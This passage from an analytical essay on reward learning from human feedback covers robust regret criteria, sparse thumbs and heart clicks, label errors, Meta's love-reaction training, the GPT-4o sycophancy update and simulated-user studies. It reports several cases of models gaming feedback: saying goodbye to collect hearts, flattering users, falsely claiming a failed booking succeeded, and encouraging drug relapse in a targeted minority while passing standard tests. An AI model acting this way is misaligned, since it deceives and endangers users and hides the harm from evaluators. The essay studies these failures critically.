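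This is more flexible than the test that Skalse and colleagues use. Suppose two rewards fit the data. Under the first, response A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Under the second, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1. The best responses differ, so the data fail the test. But always choosing A loses at most 0.1, and choosing it 91 percent of the time lowers the worst-case loss to 0.09. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing A and B equally often, but this would lose 0.5 if the first reward were true.)

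Lazzati and Metelli test the approach on a small simulated road where a driver passes balls, squares and triangles. The task is to estimate how much a person prefers one driving policy to another, and the true difference in preference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by 1.64. Halving the largest possible error is useful, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy the person prefers. Their algorithm handles only this kind of task, and its loss guarantees also account for limited data.

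Suppose the developer applies the method to C and D knowing only their approval rates, 95 and 90 percent, and that rewards lie between −100 and 1 with an approval threshold of 0. C's average reward could be anywhere from −5 to 0.95, and D's from −10 to 0.90. Choosing C could therefore lose up to 5.9 compared with choosing D, while the reverse choice could lose up to 10.95. The robust policy chooses C 65 percent of the time, with a worst-case loss of 3.8. This favours the wrong response because the labels contain no evidence that C's failures are worse, but the large worst-case loss is a reason to collect more data.

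Suppose raters also mark outcomes below −10 as disasters, and they mark all of C's failures and none of D's. D's average must then be at least −1, and C's can be at most 0.45. The robust policy chooses C only 20 percent of the time, and the worst-case loss falls to 1.2, which is lower than any number of extra approval labels could make it.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical decision theory, reports that randomised policies like these are a general feature of minimising worst-case regret, and that many different rules can achieve the same smallest worst-case regret. If the developer has to choose a single option, the choice depends on the midpoint of the possible differences between the options, as *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows for treatment decisions. With approval labels alone, C's advantage over D could be anywhere from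 −5.9 to 10.95. The midpoint is positive, so the rule would pick C.

The usual objection that preparing for the worst makes a policy too cautious is much stronger against maximising the worst-case reward than against minimising the worst-case regret. Suppose A is worth 10 under one feasible reward and 0 under another, while B is worth 1 under both. Maximising the worst-case reward means choosing B, which gives up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimising the worst-case regret means choosing A 90 percent of the time.

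Worst-case reward also depends on the absolute level of reward, which comparisons and approval labels with prompt-specific thresholds do not determine. Adding 20 to both responses under the second reward raises A's reward to 20 and B's to 21. The lowest possible reward is then 10 for A and 1 for B, so the cautious choice switches from B to A. The regrets don't change, because the difference between A and B under each reward stays the same.

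Wang, Liu and Blanchet apply both criteria to language models. They consider all rewards within a distance δ of the learned one, rather than the rewards that fit the labels. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in reward across responses. Suppose the learned rewards of two responses are 1 and 0, and δ is 2. Maximising the worst-case reward gives each response a probability of 50 percent, as if the learned rewards were equal. Minimising the worst-case regret gives the first response 75 percent. This probability falls towards 50 percent as δ grows, and is 100 percent when δ is 1 or less.

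In experiments, the regret method reached a peak score of 1.43 on a separate reward model that it hadn't trained on. Two standard methods, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20, while maximising the worst-case reward reached 0.79. The scoring model stood in for human judgement, so these results show that the regret method handles errors in a learned reward well, but they don't show that people prefer its answers. The developer also has to choose δ, and it is hard to know how wrong a reward model might be on responses that no rater has seen.

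No choice of criterion helps if the true reward lies outside the feasible set. When raters can't see an error, a feasible set constructed as if they see everything may contain only rewards that favour hiding it. The calculated worst-case loss could then be close to zero for a policy that deceives its users. Accounting for the raters' beliefs when constructing the set would bring the true reward back in, along with many others, and the worst-case loss would rise to reflect what the raters couldn't see.

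## What do clicks from real users show?

Paid annotators label every response they receive, but most users of a chat product ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A company that trains on users' clicks therefore has labels for only a small share of responses. Users who didn't click may have been content or may have given up.

### How much silence leaves open

Suppose users label 1 percent of responses, and 80 percent of those labels are good. If every user had answered, the approval rate would have been

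0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × q

where q is the approval rate among the responses that nobody labelled. The clicks contain no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.8 to 99.8 percent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that the width of such a range equals the share of missing labels, here 99 percentage points. Ten times as many users would bring ten times as many clicks but also ten times as much silence, so the range would stay the same.

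Researchers usually assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that silent users would have approved at the same rate as those who clicked. The approval rate among all users is then exactly 80 percent. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, points out that the data cannot refute this assumption, and Manski considers it rarely credible when researchers only observe what people choose to do. It is especially doubtful for thumbs ratings, because how people feel about an answer probably affects whether they click.

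Weaker assumptions can narrow the range, but not to a single value. Suppose a company shows a pop-up question to a random group of users. If 60 percent respond and 70 percent of those approve, the approval rate for the whole group is between 42 and 82 percent. A second random group is offered a small gift for responding. Half respond and 90 percent of those approve, so the rate is between 45 and 95 percent. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 45 and 82 percent. This reasoning fails if the pop-up or the gift changes how users rate the answer, and a gift might well make their ratings more generous.

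A company could instead limit how differently happy and unhappy users behave. Let p₁ be the chance that a user who approves of a response clicks thumbs up, and p₀ the chance that a user who disapproves clicks thumbs down. By Bayes' rule,

odds of "good" among labelled responses = true odds of approval × p₁/p₀

In the example, the odds of approval among labelled responses are 4 to 1. If unhappy users are between half and five times as likely to click as happy ones, the true odds are between 2 to 1 and 20 to 1, and the true approval rate is between 67 and 95 percent.

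### When happy and unhappy users click at different rates

Statisticians call this outcome-based sampling, because the outcome affects which cases enter the data. Researchers often do it on purpose. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021) gives the example of a travel survey in Hong Kong that recruits people at the airport and at railway stations. This is cheaper than sampling the whole population, but the mix of air and rail travellers in the sample depends on the recruiters.

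The logistic link copes unusually well with this. Taking logarithms of the odds formula gives

log-odds of "good" among labelled responses = (r − t)/s + log(p₁/p₀)

If p₁ and p₀ are the same for every response, uneven clicking adds one constant to every response's log-odds. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, presents this as the basic idea of a 1979 paper by Ross Prentice and Ronald Pyke. In a model with measured features, the constant changes the intercept but not the feature weights.

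Suppose 1 percent of happy users click and 4 percent of unhappy ones do. If two responses have true approval rates of 90 and 50 percent, 69 and 20 percent of their labels will be good. Both log-odds fall by log(4), or 1.39, so the gap between them is still 2.20. Raising the threshold by 1.39 noise units would have the same effect. Since approval labels never identified the threshold, this uneven clicking doesn't change the gaps we can recover.

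With links other than the logistic, the estimated gaps between responses also change. Suppose the noise is normal and three responses lie 0, 1 and 2 noise units above the threshold. With the same click rates, inverting the normal link gives gaps of 1.02 and 1.19 instead of two gaps of 1. The textbook cites a 2001 proof by Kagan that only the logistic link keeps its slopes. The order of the responses stays the same under any link, because the odds formula multiplies every response's odds by the same number.

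An analyst who knows p₁ and p₀ can correct any link. In 1977 Manski and Steven Lerman showed how to do this by giving less weight to observations whose outcomes are overrepresented in the sample. But a company knows these rates only when it does the sampling itself, not when users decide whether to click.

The company does have another useful source of information, its record of all the responses that nobody labelled. *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information* (2024) notes that data on the make-up of the whole population can restore the missing intercept. For example, suppose 60 percent of responses with a thumbs up contain a citation, 20 percent of those with a thumbs down do, and 50 percent of all responses do. If clicking depends only on whether the user approves, the overall approval rate q must satisfy

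0.5 = 0.6·q + 0.2·(1 − q)

so q is 75 percent. The company can then repeat the calculation with another feature as a check. If long answers make up 30 percent of the thumbs up, 50 percent of the thumbs down and 45 percent of all responses, q comes out at 25 percent. Both answers can't be right, so clicking must depend on something besides approval.

The ratio p₁/p₀ of happy users' click rate to unhappy users' click rate very likely varies by topic, which biases comparisons between topics. If everybody clicks twice as often on one topic, the ratio stays the same and there is no bias. But suppose that in emotional conversations 2 percent of happy users and 1 percent of unhappy users click, while for coding questions the rates are 1 and 4 percent. The first pair of rates raises log-odds by 0.69 and the second lowers them by 1.39, so emotional answers will appear 2.08 noise units better relative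 to coding answers than they are.

Clicking may also depend on how strongly the user feels. Suppose the noise is logistic and users click only when their impression of a response is at least 4 noise units above or below the threshold. A response 1 unit above the threshold then gets about 7 thumbs up for every thumbs down, compared with 2.7 if everyone clicked. An analyst who assumes everyone clicked would place the response 1.96 units above the threshold instead of 1. Treating a missing click as a middle grade between the two thumbs would fix this if users skipped clicking only when their opinion was mild, but many probably just didn't bother.

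### When the label is wrong

Users can also click the wrong thumb, or click for reasons unrelated to the answer. The standard treatment comes from Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. Let a₀ be the chance that a "bad" judgement enters the data as "good", and a₁ the chance of the opposite error. Then

P(recorded good) = a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁)·F((r − t)/s)

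The recorded approval rate stays between a₀ and 1 − a₁, however bad or good the response. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* explains that a feature's effect on recorded approval is smaller than its true effect by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates, a₀ + a₁. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the features.

Even rare errors can badly distort the rewards inferred for the best responses. If users click the wrong thumb 2 percent of the time, responses with true approval rates of 99 and 99.9 percent have observed rates of 97.0 and 97.9 percent. Under a logistic link, the gap between their inferred rewards shrinks from 2.31 noise units to 0.35. The responses stay in the same order as long as the error rates a₀ and a₁ add up to less than 1.

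If the link is known and the reward is a weighted sum of features that vary enough, an analyst can estimate the error rates from the levels at which recorded approval flattens out. If each response can have any reward, the labels can't identify the error rates or the link. In 2000 Lewbel showed how to identify the error rates without knowing the link, using a continuous variable that affects the true outcome but not the errors.

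Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, get bounds from a variable that takes as few as two values. A company that randomly assigns users to versions of a model could use the version as this variable, if it affects how much people like the answers but not how often they misclick. Suppose recorded approval is 60, 75 and 90 percent for three versions. The rate at which bad judgements become good labels can't exceed 60 percent, or the worst version would have scored higher. The rate of the opposite error can't exceed 10 percent, or the best version would have scored lower. True approval of the middle version is then between (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 37.5 percent and 0.75/0.90 ≈ 83 percent.

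Survey answers can contain large errors. Mondal and Wang cite evidence that people misreport their participation in a US food stamp programme at rates ranging from 23 percent in one survey to 50 percent in another, and suggest shame as one reason. Their method allows error rates to differ between groups, which matters if some users click thumbs up out of politeness.

Coding silence as "bad" is an extreme version of this error. If a happy user clicks with probability c and nobody else clicks, then a₀ is 0, a₁ is 1 − c, and the chance of a click is c·F((r − t)/s). When clicks are rare, the log-odds of a click are almost exactly log(c) plus the logarithm of the approval rate. Under a logistic link, responses with approval rates of 50, 90 and 99 percent should have gaps of 2.20 and 2.40. If c is 0.1 percent, the gaps in the log-odds of a click are only 0.59 and 0.10. The order is still right,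 but only if c is the same for every response.

### Meta's love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on this kind of signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1 percent of messages get one. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, labeled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not, and added enough messages with hearts to make up 10 percent of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the label using cross-entropy loss, which BCO also uses. They call the model's output P[Love].

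Raising the share of hearts from 0.1 to 10 percent multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, which adds 4.7 to every log-odds. A message that the model scores at 50 percent therefore has a true chance of about 0.9 percent of getting a heart. Meta chose the sampling rates, so it could subtract the 4.7 if it needed the true level. Training hardly depends on the true level, because the method only picks the best of four candidate responses to each prompt.

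P[Love] predicted clicks very well. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, and compared each version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. Changing the zero point or unit of the scores wouldn't change the correlation, so this result doesn't test whether the scores are too high or too low overall, although the researchers also report that the model was reasonably well calibrated.

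They next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Meta assigned users to the versions at random.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
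| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The average P[Love] score rose by 18 percent for the moderate version and 33 percent for the aggressive one. These increases are somewhat larger than those in hearts, but both lie within the confidence intervals for the actual changes in hearts. Han and colleagues also say the helpfulness reward fell by 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages are not meaningful because the reward, unlike a probability, has an arbitrary zero. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 is easier to interpret. If it applied equally to every response, the Bradley-Terry model would imply that annotators prefer the baseline's answer 56 percent of the time.

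In absolute terms, the 28 percent increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The evidence for it is strong (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹), but weaker for the 9.7 percent increase (p = 0.034). Both p-values treat messages as independent, but Meta randomised users, who may each send many messages, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. This matters most for the moderate version.

The main change in behaviour was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The two versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and could say goodbye turn after turn when users typed gibberish.

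The training data explain the goodbyes. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In the formula above, the chance of a heart is the chance that the user is happy multiplied by c, the chance that a happy user clicks. Saying goodbye probably raises c. The labels identify only the product, so P[Love] could not have learned to separate the two factors from any amount of this kind of data. It learned to predict clicks well, and it rewarded whatever made them more likely.

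Meta counted hearts per message, so goodbyes could also raise the measured rate by shortening conversations, even if users gave no more hearts. If one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and each has ten chatbot messages, the rate is 0.1 percent. With eight messages each, it is 0.125 percent.

Meta had some evidence that hearts reflect more than habit. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjusting for several other characteristics. For thumbs up, the figure was 5 percent. But people who like a chatbot are likely both to click and to return, so this doesn't show that changing the chatbot to get more hearts would keep more users. Han and colleagues warn that the model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and conclude that companies should use it only alongside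 other checks.

They also tested whether unpaired labels can teach a model to compare two responses to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of human comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels picked the preferred response only 3 percent less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. This suggests that missing pairs do little harm, but the experiment didn't test the effect of missing clicks, because every response the researchers kept had a label.

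### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

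OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the update's changes, including training on thumbs and changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. The incident therefore doesn't prove that training on thumbs makes models sycophantic.

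The account is good evidence that OpenAI used thumbs as a reward and later suspected that they had done harm. It does not separate their effect from that of the other changes, or show which of two ways they could have done harm. Users may have rewarded agreement directly, or adding any reward, even a harmless one, may have weakened the signal that was restraining the model. Comparing the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward would measure the total effect of the thumbs. Replacing the thumbs with an unrelated reward of the same weight would help to separate the two mechanisms.

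The episode is more informative about testing. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. Its user trials also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on these ratings will flatter them and then do well in a trial that counts the ratings. Such a trial can confirm that the model earns more approval, but it can't reveal that approval no longer reflects quality. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user trials go well.

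### Simulated users

Experiments with simulated users can isolate the effect of the feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then ran the next round with the updated model.

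In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

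The researchers then made most users in the second setting reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Averages over all users detect this poorly, because a change affecting 2 percent of users can move an overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored about the same as before training.

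Volunteered labels could make such a minority more influential. If 2 percent of users click 25 times as often as the rest, they supply about a third of the labels. Williams and colleagues didn't model differences in click rates, but the users who depend most on a chatbot may also be the most inclined to send it hearts.

The remedies they tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying about the booking and instead discourage users from booking, which the filter recognised less well.

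The experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They argue that this matters less because their result for 2 percent of users shows that even a small minority is enough. That is persuasive if the model can recognise the minority from what they write, but it cannot single out users who reveal nothing about themselves.
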